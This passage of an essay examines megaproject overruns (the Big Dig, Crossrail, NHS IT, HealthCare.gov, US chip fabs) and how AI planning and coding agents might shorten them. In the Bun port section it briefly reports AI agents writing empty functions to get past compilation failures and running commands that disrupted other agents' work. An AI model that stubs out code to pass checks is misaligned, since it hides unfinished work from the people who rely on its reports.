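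The supplier, Powers Fasteners, tested the fast-setting epoxy for creep in 1995 and 1996, and it failed. Yet the company's manual described setting time as the only difference from the standard version, which had passed. In December 1999 the tunnel's design firm received a draft product evaluation that limited the fast-setting version to short-term loads. The firm approved the rods without asking which version the contractor was using. The restriction appears in a long paragraph under the tenth finding of the published evaluation.

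By then the rods were already slipping, and a worker had noticed the first ones in September 1999, about a month after crews hung that part of the ceiling. B/PB suspected poor installation, but its design manager complained in an email that nobody had established the cause. The contractor replaced the loose rods using the same epoxy and tested them with a stronger pull, but the test was too brief to reveal creep. More rods slipped in 2001 despite having passed the stronger test, and the contractor replaced and retested those too.

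After the accident, researchers hung constant loads from new rods set in the same epoxy. Rods carrying 4,000 pounds came out within 82 days, and even 1,000 pounds caused significant creep. Each rod in the tunnel had to carry up to about 2,600 pounds. B/PB or the contractor could have run this test in 1999, more than three years before the tunnel opened. The authorities later decided that the stretch where the ceiling fell did not need a suspended ceiling.

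An AI system that read every document would probably have noticed the restriction on the epoxy and asked which version was in use. It could also have explained why the stronger test proved nothing. It might have done less to change the decision to continue, because B/PB's own engineers had already asked the right question and received no answer.

### Digital models and their record

Flyvbjerg and colleagues doubted that digital building models prevent overruns. There is only weak evidence of measured savings from clash detection, in which software searches the models for parts that occupy the same space. The most widely quoted figures come from a 2007 Stanford University review of 32 projects, which reported that clash detection saved up to 10% of the contract value and that project time fell by up to 7%. These are the best results rather than averages, and all 32 projects used building models,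 so the figures do not show how the projects would have gone without the models. In *Boston's Big Dig*, from the surveyors' professional body RICS, one expert says modern cost tools would have made a significant difference in Boston, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

Boston's records allow a rough estimate of what better design coordination could have saved. Changes that the managers attributed to further design work came to about 3% of the value of the construction contracts, which is probably too low because many changes were not classified. The inspector general counted $730 million in changes on contracts that began before designers had finished, or about 9%, which is probably too high because some of those changes had other causes. Neither figure includes the cost of administering the changes.

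Clash detection finds conflicts only between objects in the model, so it would have missed the arena, which nobody had drawn. AI planning could also check the drawings against building permits, property records and site photographs, but it still could not have found an old pipe that nobody had recorded.

Changes continued on the Big Dig even after the project built its own advanced database in the 1990s to track individual contract tasks, according to the National Academies. A database can record that two sections conflict, but engineers still have to redesign one of them, and AI could do much of that work too.

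Finishing the drawings early would not have prevented every change. B/PB started designing a toll plaza six years before construction, and the turnpike authority then demanded more than $2 million in changes, mostly to keep up with new technology. If design had taken little work, B/PB could have updated the drawings just before asking for bids. B/PB also said it had advertised three other contracts with unfinished designs to avoid missing a chance at federal funding. AI planning might have finished those designs before the deadline.

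## Crossrail and the limits of adding workers

When a project falls behind, its managers often bring in more people, as Southern Nuclear did at Vogtle. The managers of Crossrail, a new railway under London, tried this in 2018, but it helped little.

Crossrail's trains run between Reading and Heathrow in the west and Shenfield and Abbey Wood in the east. The project included 42 kilometres of new tunnels and ten new stations. Britain's transport department and Transport for London (TfL) sponsored it and set up Crossrail Ltd to build it. In 2010 they agreed to open the central section in December 2018, but it opened in May 2022, 41 months late. The cost overrun was milder, with the May 2021 forecast of £18.9 billion 28% above the 2010 budget of £14.8 billion, excluding the trains.

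### A fixed opening date

Tunnelling finished in 2015, but crews still had to fit out the stations and install track, power, ventilation and signals. According to the National Audit Office's *Completing Crossrail* (2019), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the fixed date drove much of the decision-making. Crossrail Ltd planned for some contractors to finish stations while others equipped the tunnels and tested the systems.

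This left each of the 36 main contracts exposed to delays on the others. Track crews needed access to station sites that weren't ready, and by March 2016 the contractor for track and tunnel systems had done 28% of its work instead of the planned 49%. By January of that year, contractors had sent Crossrail Ltd 21,000 notices of changes and delays for which they might claim money. As the work fell behind a fixed opening date, more of it had to happen at once, which builders call schedule compression.

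Crossrail Ltd kept its December 2018 opening date until August 2018, although it had reason to expect a later opening. Its schedule was a set of ambitious targets meant to push contractors, and it left out many of the links between their work. In February 2018 the programme director told the sponsors that the main contractors' own schedules, simply added together, ended in 2020.

The trains added another dependency. Their software had to switch between three signalling systems, and engineers needed to test it on moving trains in tunnels with working power and signals. A failed transformer connection in October 2017 delayed these tests by three months. In early 2018, with little time left, Crossrail Ltd alternated between testing and construction. The software was too immature for the tests to reveal much, and testing took up time and space that the builders needed. The main tests began in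 January 2019, 11 months late.

### More people, then fewer

Crossrail Ltd tried to speed up work at Paddington station during 2018, but the National Audit Office found that this had little effect on productivity. The station's forecast cost rose by 21% between March and December, from £473 million to £571 million. Extra resources also failed to speed up the contract for track and tunnel systems, whose forecast cost rose by £189 million over the same months. Part of both increases came from keeping crews on site after the opening was delayed, so it is unclear how much the attempts to speed up work cost on their own.

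Siemens, which supplied communications and control equipment, had planned for about 30 technicians to test one station after another. Because the stations were late, the company had to prepare to test many at once. In August 2018 Siemens needed 144 technicians and had only 88, because few people had the necessary skills. A full team might not have helped much, because other contractors were late installing the equipment that the technicians were supposed to test.

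The stations were also further from completion than they looked. Crossrail Ltd reported Paddington as 94% complete in October 2018, but had not handed it over to its maintainer by the end of May 2021. New managers, who arrived in late 2018, found work that nobody had done, faulty fire doors, and equipment that did not match its records, according to the National Audit Office's *Crossrail* (2021). The central section needed about 200,000 documents to prove it was safe, and many of the contractors' documents were incomplete. The previous managers had planned to check about one in ten. They had also cut central staff, including planners and risk managers, by about a third during 2018 because they expected to open on time.

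In March 2020 the pandemic stopped construction for about nine weeks. Crossrail Ltd and its contractors replanned the remaining work to include some periods of round-the-clock construction. In August about 2,000 people were working on site, less than half the number before the pandemic. Yet between September 2020 and April 2021 contractors met about 90% of their milestones, compared with about 30% earlier.

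The episode suggests that a shortage of people had not been the main reason Crossrail missed milestones. It does not show that half the workers achieved three times as much, because the new plan was more realistic and allowed more time, and Crossrail Ltd had lowered the earlier score by adding milestones as it went along. The company reported that detailed planning had made contractors more productive, but the National Audit Office gives no figures for output per worker.

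### Why each extra worker adds less

Suppose a station's equipment room has space for ten people, but pipefitters, electricians and duct installers each send a crew of six. An electrician cannot reach the ceiling because the duct crew's platform is in the way, so she waits, or starts somewhere else and comes back later. This is trade stacking, in which crews from several trades work in the same space and slow each other down.

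Other shared resources run short too. If a hoist lifts 60 people an hour, the last of 60 workers reaches the job after an hour and the last of 120 after two. Foremen have more people to supervise, and experienced workers spend time helping new ones. Overtime avoids the crowding, but tired people make mistakes, and fixing those mistakes takes more overtime. Contractor's *Schedule Compression Can Hurt Productivity on Job* points out that a firm with 1,000 hours of work left cannot hire 1,000 workers and finish in an hour. Software managers call a similar effect Brooks's law.

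Imagine that a manager increases the workforce by 50% and each worker becomes 25% less productive. Output rises to 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 times its old level, so a task that would have taken twelve months takes nearly eleven. Labour costs 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 times as much for each unit of work. If every extra worker reduces productivity by the same amount, output has already peaked:

| Workers | Output per worker | Total output | Labour cost per unit |
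|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 125 | 87.5% | 109 | 114 |
| 150 | 75% | 112.5 | 133 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 200 |

On these invented figures, doubling the workforce doubles the labour bill and saves no time at all.

### How large the losses are

Real losses are hard to measure because late projects have many problems at once. Construction SuperConference's *Decoding the Mystery of Productivity Claims* (2021) reproduces a list of 24 factors that affect productivity, drawn up by a cost engineers' association. The list includes crowding, fatigue and diluted supervision, but also bad weather and defective design.

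Some studies have measured the effect of overtime fairly directly. *Scheduled Overtime and Labor Productivity*, published in 1997, used 121 weeks of data from four industrial projects and found that crews lost 10–15% of their efficiency when they worked 50 or 60 hours a week. With a 15% loss, a 60-hour week produces the same output as 51 normal hours, or 28% more than a 40-hour week. If the extra hours earn time and a half, each unit of work costs 37% more in wages. The loss may be larger when overtime continues for long periods, since the studies that Bechtel cited at V.C. Summer imply a loss of about 30% after two months of 58-hour weeks.

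The evidence on crowding is weaker. In *CPM Schedule Density*, Ottesen (2019) used the schedules of five construction projects, three of them high-rise buildings, to measure how many activities overlapped in time. He found a strong correlation between this overlap and recorded labour productivity. But five projects are a small sample, and another factor, such as late drawings, could have both pushed tasks together and slowed the crews. *Impacted Productivity*, an article by the consultancy D. Brown Management, says each worker needs about 200 square feet (19 square metres) and that having less can reduce productivity by up to 50%, but it gives no data for either figure.

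Studies of schedule compression have larger samples. *Quantifying the Impact of Schedule Compression on Labor Productivity* (2007) drew on 66 mechanical and 37 sheet metal projects across the United States and found that compression reduced productivity. SMACNA, an American association of sheet metal contractors, published a study with the same result for overtime, shift work and overmanning. Contractors use such research to claim money from owners, so the association had an interest in the result. For those claims, ENR's *What Works When Contractors Calculate Project Disruption Claims* recommends a project's own records over general studies. That is sensible because the size of the loss can differ greatly between sites, though the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt.

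### What better sequencing could recover

Crews can lose much of their time even when nobody has added workers. *Work Force Motivation and Productivity on Large Jobs* (Borcherding and Garner, 1981) reported on questionnaires and interviews with more than 1,300 craft workers and foremen at eleven power plant projects and a nuclear processing facility, though later papers give other numbers of sites. On average, workers lost 23 hours a week to crowding, clashes between crews, and waiting for materials, tools, inspections and instructions, and they spent nearly six more hours redoing work.

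That leaves about 11 hours of a 40-hour week for new work. Recovering half of the 23 hours would have doubled the output of the same workforce, whereas adding 50% more workers raised output by 12.5% in the invented example. New workers on a site like that would mostly have waited for tools.

The figures are the workers' own estimates, and they may have exaggerated delays they blamed on managers. The sites also dated from a bad period for productivity. *Factors influencing the motivation and productivity of craftsmen and foremen*, a report for the US Department of Energy, which also sponsored the survey, quotes an industry expert's estimate that productivity at power plant sites had fallen by 4% a year since 1970. But workers made the same complaints decades later. In a 2009 paper, *Construction Craft Workers’ Perceptions of the Factors Affecting Their Productivity*, 1,996 American workers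 rated 83 factors. They rated tools, materials, drawings and equipment as having the greatest effect, and site managers could have dealt with most of the harmful factors.

AI planning suits these problems well. It could confirm that parts, tools and drawings are ready before a crew sets out, and keep two trades from booking the same room at the same time. Ottesen notes that most contractors leave labour and other resources out of their schedules, although including them should make trade stacking less likely. AI could add those details and update them daily.

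At Crossrail, AI planning could have combined the 36 contracts into one schedule and shown which late stations would block the track crews. It could also have checked every safety document as it arrived, instead of one in ten. In April 2019 the new managers aimed to open the line between October 2020 and March 2021. It opened 14 to 19 months later than that, mostly because more work remained than they knew, although the pandemic contributed. Earlier checks would have exposed much of that work years sooner, while contractors still had crews in place, but people would still have had to do the physical work, such as replacing the fire doors.

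Some waiting would remain under any schedule. Concrete has to harden before it can carry a load, and only so many people can work in a room at once. Tests also have a fixed order. Crossrail Ltd had to run empty trains through the tunnels, then rehearse normal service and evacuations with volunteers, before TfL could carry passengers. The first of these test runs took place in May 2021, just over a year before the line opened. If a test reveals a software fault, engineers have to fix it and test again. More simulation could have caught some faults earlier without occupying the tunnels, but the final tests needed the finished railway.

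Skilled testers were also scarce. TfL usually brought one new or refurbished station into service a year, and Crossrail had ten. Crossrail's managers eventually concentrated the testers on two stations at a time. AI could have prepared much of the testers' paperwork, which might have let the same people handle more stations.

### Night shifts and robots

A second shift adds workers without crowding the site. Twenty people in the equipment room built for ten would get in each other's way, but ten can work by day and ten by night. Even if the night crew is 20% less productive, the room's daily output rises by 80%.

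Night work has its own difficulties. Willenbrock, Thomas and Francis (1987), in *Factors Affecting Outage Construction Efficiency*, studied office and supervisory staff during a shutdown at one nuclear plant and listed shift handovers among the problem areas. A night shift also needs its own foremen, inspectors and deliveries, and neighbours may object to the noise. AI planning could make handovers easier by keeping an exact record of what each crew finished, but it could not supply a second team of qualified electricians.

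Round-the-clock work saves less time when part of the job is waiting. Suppose each floor of a building takes six days of work on a single shift, then four days for the concrete to harden. Three equally productive shifts would cut the working time by two-thirds, to two days, but the concrete would still need four. Each floor would take six days instead of ten, a saving of 40%.

Robots could work all three shifts without fatigue, and small ones could reach spaces too tight for a person. Robots would ease the shortage of workers, but even if they sped up installation, the concrete would take just as long to harden. They would also take up floor space and need hoists and deliveries, and people might have to stay clear of the larger machines.

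## Large software projects

At Crossrail, software was one late component among many, but other large projects consist almost entirely of software. IT projects in Flyvbjerg's 2026 database cost 73% more than forecast on average, an overrun about as large as that of hydroelectric dams and almost five times that of roads. Software needs no forgings, little concrete and no knowledge of the ground, so these overruns suggest that thinking is sometimes the bottleneck in megaprojects.

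Large software projects overrun partly because most are the first of their kind, and their builders keep discovering things that nobody knew at the start. Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, so owners rarely pay to have the same one written twice. Solar builders install the same panel thousands of times, and their projects overrun the least, even though the work is physical.

### Usually on budget, sometimes far over it

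In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) examined 1,471 projects with an average cost of $167 million, 92% of them run by public agencies. The average cost overrun was 27%, almost the same as for the 258 transport projects in the 2002 study. But one in six went over budget by 200% on average and over schedule by almost 70%. Those projects add about 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

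A later study covers more projects, most of them much smaller. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, had cost figures for 4,677 projects, with a median estimate of $0.7 million. The median project cost what its owner expected, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate. The difference came from 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimates. (The study gives their share as 26.5%, but 495 is about 11% of 4,677.) The researchers fitted a curve called a power law to this group:

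share of the group costing more than x times the estimate = (x ÷ 2)^−1.3

On this curve, 41 of every 100 projects in the group cost more than four times their estimates, and 12 cost more than ten times. The group's average is about 8.7 times the estimate, which implies that the other 89% of projects finished roughly on budget.

The 2026 database shows the same pattern. If all the projects with overruns below 50% finished on budget on average, the others must have had roughly these overruns:

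| Project type | Average overrun | Share above 50% | Implied average for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 39% | 27% | 140% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 200% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 220% |
| IT | 73% | 18% | 410% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 233% | 52% | 450% |

The typical IT project therefore does rather well, and software is not the worst kind of project on average, since only its extreme cases are among the worst.

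Delays are less extreme than cost overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had schedules for 962 projects, and on their curve about 20% of the projects that took more than twice as long as planned took more than four times as long. *Overspend?* (2013) reports that a typical public-sector project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than expected. Projects had an 18% chance of an extreme overrun, typically 130% over budget and 41% late. Industrial growth depends on how long projects take, so the cost figures make software look like a bigger obstacle than it is.

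Only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached shared their data, and the study leaves out cancelled projects, so the true record may be worse. Percentages exaggerate mistakes on tiny budgets. The largest percentage overrun came from a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. But extreme overruns were about as common among large projects as among small ones.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns arise because the parts of a system depend on each other, so a fault in one forces changes in many. They simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each, and the overruns followed a power law. But nearly one in five simulated projects cost more than about 29 times its budget, which real projects hardly ever do, so the simulation shows only that the mechanism is possible. The clothing company Levi Strauss is a better illustration. In 2003 it began replacing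 its systems on a budget of less than $5 million. Walmart, a major customer, required the new system to connect to its own. During the switchover Levi Strauss could not fill orders, closed three distribution centres for a week and took a $192.5 million charge, according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier.

### The Standish surveys

The best-known figures on software failure are older and much less reliable. In 1994 the Standish Group, an American consultancy, reported that only 16% of software projects succeeded, that 31% were cancelled, and that the rest had an average cost overrun of 189%. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold pointed out in 2006 that other surveys of the period had found average overruns of about a third. They suspected that Standish had collected stories of failure rather than a representative sample, and noted that Standish had not made clear whether 189% was the overrun or the total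 cost as a share of the estimate.

Eveleens and Verhoef objected in 2010 to the way Standish defined success. Standish counted a project as a success if it met its original estimates of cost, time and features, so a company could score perfectly by always estimating far too high. A company with accurate, unbiased estimates would have about half its projects counted as failures.

### England's National Programme for IT

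In 2002 the British government launched a programme to give every National Health Service patient in England an electronic care record by 2010. The health department quickly signed contracts with four suppliers covering five regions, before doctors and hospitals had agreed on what the records should contain. Hospitals had different ways of working and often already had systems that suited them. They had not chosen the suppliers, and many were reluctant to switch.

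Two of the suppliers soon left. Accenture handed its regions to another supplier, CSC, and the department ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008 after they failed to agree on new terms. In 2011 the National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion spent so far on detailed care records had not been value for money. By then the department had given up on replacing every hospital's system and was letting hospitals build on what they had. The government announced the end of the programme that September. Two years later a parliamentary committee reported that none of the 220 hospitals and other health organisations originally covered by CSC's contracts had a fully working version of CSC's system.

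The National Programme for IT in the NHS could count as a success in a database of cost overruns. The National Audit Office put its expected cost at £12.4 billion in 2006, and by 2013 the Department of Health's forecast was £9.8 billion, largely because the suppliers delivered less than planned.

The programme's rollout of digital X-ray systems did go well. By the end of 2007 suppliers had installed them in every acute hospital trust in England. Radiologists already wanted to stop using film, and they did not have to agree with every other department on what a patient's record should contain.

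AI could have written the care records software faster and found contradictions between hospitals' requirements before the department signed contracts, but it could not have decided whether hospitals had to give up their own systems.

### HealthCare.gov

The American government opened HealthCare.gov on 1 October 2013 to sell health insurance in 36 states. Most visitors could not get through the site, and six people enrolled on the first day. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, had hired contractors before it knew what the site would have to do. The number of states that would use it was uncertain until early 2013. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported that the main contract's cost had grown from $56 million to more than $209 million, and blamed poor planning and oversight.

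In 2016 the US health department's inspector general found that nobody had been clearly in charge of building HealthCare.gov, policy decisions had come late, and managers had carried on despite repeated warnings. Contractors told Congress that they had tested the complete system for only about two weeks before the site opened.

In late October the White House put Jeffrey Zients, a former budget official, in charge of repairs and brought in a few engineers from companies such as Google. They installed tools that showed which parts of the system were failing. They also had the site cache frequently requested data so that it could retrieve it quickly. By 1 December the government had made more than 400 fixes and said that the site could handle 50,000 users at once. The share of requests that failed had fallen from about 6% to under 1%.

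There were few newcomers, but hundreds of contractors' employees did much of the work. The site was also incomplete. An official told Congress in November that 30–40% of the wider system, including the part that would pay insurers, still had to be built.

Even so, the repair took about two months after more than two years of development, and better thinking clearly helped. An AI system could have simulated thousands of simultaneous users before the opening and traced the failures to their causes. The repair team also had advantages the original developers lacked, because the rules were settled, one person could make decisions, and everyone could see what the site had to do. Before the opening, AI would have had to wait for the same late policy decisions, and its warnings would have gone to managers who had ignored other warnings.

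### Brooks's law

The small repair team fits a rule that Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, set out in *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers need training, and more people have to keep each other informed. If everyone has to talk to everyone else, the number of communication paths among n people is:

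n(n − 1) ÷ 2

A team of ten people has 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other. A team of fifty has 1,225, about 27 times as many. That number is an upper limit, because good managers divide a program into parts with agreed interfaces so that most pairs don't need to talk.

Suppose ten programmers have three months of work left and their manager adds five more. For two months the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time, so the team completes 15 person-months of work instead of 20. If coordination then reduces the larger team's output by 10%, the remaining 15 person-months take about 1.1 months. The project finishes a few days later than it would have without the extra people.

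With six months of work left, the same newcomers would have saved about three weeks. Brooks called his law an oversimplification, and it applies best when a project is nearly finished and the work is hard to divide.

### Bun and GitHub Copilot

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may weaken Brooks's law. The creator of Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript code, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's AI, Claude, translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026 under one engineer's supervision. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, during which they could not have improved it in other ways. Sumner works at Anthropic,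 which bought Bun in 2025.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them down in a guide. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each new file, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compilation errors and worked through Bun's existing tests until the new version passed all of them.

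At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once. They read the same guide and worked on separate files, which avoided the 2,016 communication paths needed for each agent to talk to all the others. Even so, within about two minutes some were running commands that disrupted other agents' work, so Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the program. Some agents also wrote empty functions in place of code that would not compile, until Sumner changed their instructions. A new agent could start as soon as it had read the guide, whereas a new programmer may need months.

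Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced despite passing the tests, all since fixed. In one, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests missed this, but users with large projects ran into the limit. Eight weeks after the port, the new version was still a preview, although Anthropic had been using it in its own coding tool since mid-June. From the start of the port to that June release, the work took about six and a half weeks rather than 11 days, still far less than a year.

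GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, used AI agents to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot coding assistant as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite took about three and a half months, including roughly three weeks of lead engineer Stephen Toub's time, and cost around $120,000 in AI use. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases along the way, and no human read all of the new code. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that the "one engineer" headline leaves out colleagues who reviewed the work and built the connections to other software.

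### Why a port is easier

A port moves an existing program to a new language or platform, and is the closest software comes to building a second reactor of the same design. The old program already shows what the new one should do, including details nobody wrote down, so agents can check their own work against it. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a tool that runs both programs on identical inputs and compares the results. The tool also inserts faults to see whether the tests catch them.

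Some old programs make poor specifications. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, warns that in ageing systems much of what matters lies outside the code, in employees' knowledge and in what other teams have come to rely on. Microsoft's target is for one engineer to port a million lines in a month. Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise multi-million-line systems in months. The Bun port exceeded Microsoft's rate, so that speed is possible. But Bun had more than 60,000 tests and a supervisor who had written its first version, and a tax office with forty-year-old software may have neither.

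AI agents can also write new systems quickly. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a program that three engineers built with agents in five months, starting with no human-written code and ending with about a million lines. This is good evidence that agents can write code without an existing program to build on. But three colleagues can settle most questions about a program among themselves, while the designers of a national health record have to satisfy hospitals, doctors and patients.

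Results from whole companies suggest that the next constraint is other people's time. Uber used AI agents to remove more than 16,000 obsolete feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) and over a million lines of code, according to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026). The teams that owned the code still reviewed the changes. Mitic and Kelly-Fenton (2026) explain in *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* that the volume of proposed changes became a bottleneck at Spotify, where an agent updates code across thousands of repositories. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* reports that agents can finish the coding for customers in months, but the pace still depends on how the organisation manages the change. Anthropic sells such agents, so it has little reason to exaggerate their limits. These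 are all changes to existing systems inside companies, so they are weak evidence of how a new government system would go.

### Engineering or agreement

This record can be read to mean that human thinking was the bottleneck and AI removes it. The ports are strong evidence for this, because programmers had been able to do such work for decades, but it took so long that Sumner would never have attempted it by hand. HealthCare.gov is partial evidence, because skilled engineers quickly fixed faults that the original contractors had left.

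The other explanation is that projects were slow because people could not agree on what to build. The National Programme for IT is the clearest example. The speed of the ports also fits, since nobody had to agree on what the new program should do. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe a success that fits too: the bank Emirates NBD replaced its core systems only 7% late and 18% over budget, although a merger had doubled the size of the project. Its managers resisted changes to the scope and kept the same team.

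Suppose a public software system takes 48 months: 12 to agree on what it should do, 24 to write and correct it, and 12 to introduce it and train its users. If AI cuts the writing and correction to two months, the system still takes 26 months, and it would take 24 even if that stage were instant.

But AI programming can make agreement easier. Users often find out what they want only when they try something, and AI agents could give them several working versions within weeks. If that halved the time needed for agreement, the invented system would take 20 months. Officials could also change a rule late without wasting years of work, though they might then put off more decisions.

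Some projects could need less agreement. A single care records system for whole regions of England made sense partly because writing and maintaining a separate one for each hospital would have cost too much. With AI, each hospital could keep a system suited to its own work, and the hospitals would have to agree only on how to exchange records. Doctors would still have to agree on what a shared record must contain, and each hospital would have to test its system and train its staff while continuing to treat patients.

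## Chip factories in Arizona, Ohio and Texas

An advanced chip factory, or fab, costs well over $10 billion. Between 2020 and 2022, three companies announced new fabs in the United States: Intel, Samsung of South Korea, and TSMC of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms. All three later postponed production, TSMC at first because it lacked skilled workers, and Intel and Samsung mainly because they lacked customers.

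### From permits to working chips

A fab's owner needs permits before building, mostly from state and local governments. The federal Environmental Protection Agency issues less than 5% of American environmental permits, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) cites a White House finding that clean-air permits can take 12 to 18 months for some large projects.

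Builders then put up the shell, which accounts for 20–40% of the capital cost. They build a cleanroom with almost dust-free air inside it and connect supplies of electricity, very pure water and gases. Crews next install the tools, which account for most of the cost. One extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip, arrives in 40 freight containers. Engineers adjust each tool, then qualify the whole process by making test chips and checking that they work reliably. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that building a fab takes two to three years and raising its output takes another one to two years.

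During that last stage, engineers improve the yield, the share of chips that work. A simple model is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of one-square-centimetre phone chips work, but only 2% of AI processors eight times that size. Cutting the defects to 0.1 raises the yields to 90% and 45%. Real AI processors do better because designers include spare circuits.

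A silicon wafer takes about three months to go through more than a thousand steps, so engineers who change an early step may wait most of that time to see the effect on finished chips. Six rounds of changes, one after another, take 18 months. AI might halve the number of rounds by choosing better experiments, but it would not process the wafers faster. Engineers can shorten some rounds by testing only a few steps at a time.

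### Build times in Taiwan, China and the United States

VerWey used an industry database, World Fab Forecast, to compare 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when it was 642 in Taiwan and 675 in China.

VerWey attributes part of the American slowdown to permits. But the count starts when construction does, so it leaves out any time owners spend getting permits beforehand. It also includes time when owners stop work because demand is weak. Intel began building Fab 42 in Arizona in 2011, left it empty for several years and opened it in 2020. The American average for the 2010s covers only 22 fabs, so if Fab 42 is one of them, it raises that average by about 110 days, two-fifths of the gap with Taiwan.

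The comparison also leaves out fabs that had not started production by December 2020, so it misses slow projects from the end of the decade. This probably favors China most, because it was building so many fabs.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and started building in April 2021. The first tools arrived 20 months later. At that point, TSMC (2022) expected to start production there in 2024 and at a second fab in 2026. In July 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that too few workers had the expertise to install the equipment, and postponed production at the first fab to 2025. The company planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan.

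Arizona's construction unions objected, saying their members had the necessary skills and TSMC was blaming them for its own poor management. They asked Congress to block visas for about 500 Taiwanese workers. In December 2023 the two sides reached an agreement on training and safety that also allowed TSMC to bring in specialists. The fab started commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024, as Focus Taiwan reported, so it met its original target year after all. The shortage was probably real, but a few hundred experienced people may have been enough to relieve it.

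Local rules also slowed the work. In January 2025 Wei said that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, partly because so many steps needed permits. Phoenix had no detailed codes for such a plant, and he said TSMC had paid $35 million to help write about 18,000 rules. The first fab took about 43 months from the start of construction to production. That is roughly twice the Taiwanese average in VerWey's data, although the fab was probably larger and more complex than most in that average. AI could have drafted the rules in days, but officials would still have had to check and adopt them.

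Yield was not an obstacle in Arizona. The head of TSMC's American business said in October 2024 that early yields there were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) later put the yield at around 92%. TSMC had used a closely related process in Taiwan since 2020, so its engineers could bring a working recipe.

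The later fabs have not been consistently faster:

| Fab | Construction began | First tools | First production target | Actual or latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 2021 | December 2022 | 2024 | Late 2024 |
| Second | By December 2022 | Late 2026 (planned) | 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | April 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | By 2030 | – |
| Fourth | Early work by April 2026 | – | – | – |
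| Fifth | December 2026 | – | – | – |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the planned tool dates. At the second fab, TSMC plans to go from first tools to production in about a year, half the time the first fab needed. This suggests that TSMC's installers are now more experienced, though the first fab's early tools may have arrived well before crews could install the rest. But the wait for tools is due to be 29 months at the third fab, compared with 20 at the first. TSMC started building the third fab within hours of receiving a permit (Wccftech, *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*), so the wait for the permit had probably delayed construction.

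The second fab's dates also depended on money and demand. In January 2024, when TSMC postponed the fab to 2027 or 2028, Liu said the plans depended partly on how much support the American government would provide. Two years later, TSMC brought production forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reported.

TSMC has now promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona and build 12 facilities there, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reported that the company broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the schedule for the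 latest investment would depend mostly on the market and customer demand.

### Intel in Ohio

Intel announced two Ohio fabs in January 2022 and expected the first to start production in 2025. It later delayed the start to 2027, then in February 2025 delayed it again to 2030 or 2031, according to ENR. The second fab is due to start in 2032.

Intel's explanations for the Ohio delays were mainly financial. In 2022 it put off the groundbreaking ceremony while Congress debated subsidies for chipmakers. In 2024 it lost almost $19 billion, cut about 15,000 jobs and suspended its dividend. Manufacturing chief Naga Chandrasekaran told employees that the 2025 postponement would let Intel finish the project "in a financially responsible manner". He added that Intel could speed up "if customer demand warrants", as quoted in Fortune's *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant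 in 2025* (2025). In July 2025 its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff that Intel had built too much capacity too early, and slowed the Ohio work again.

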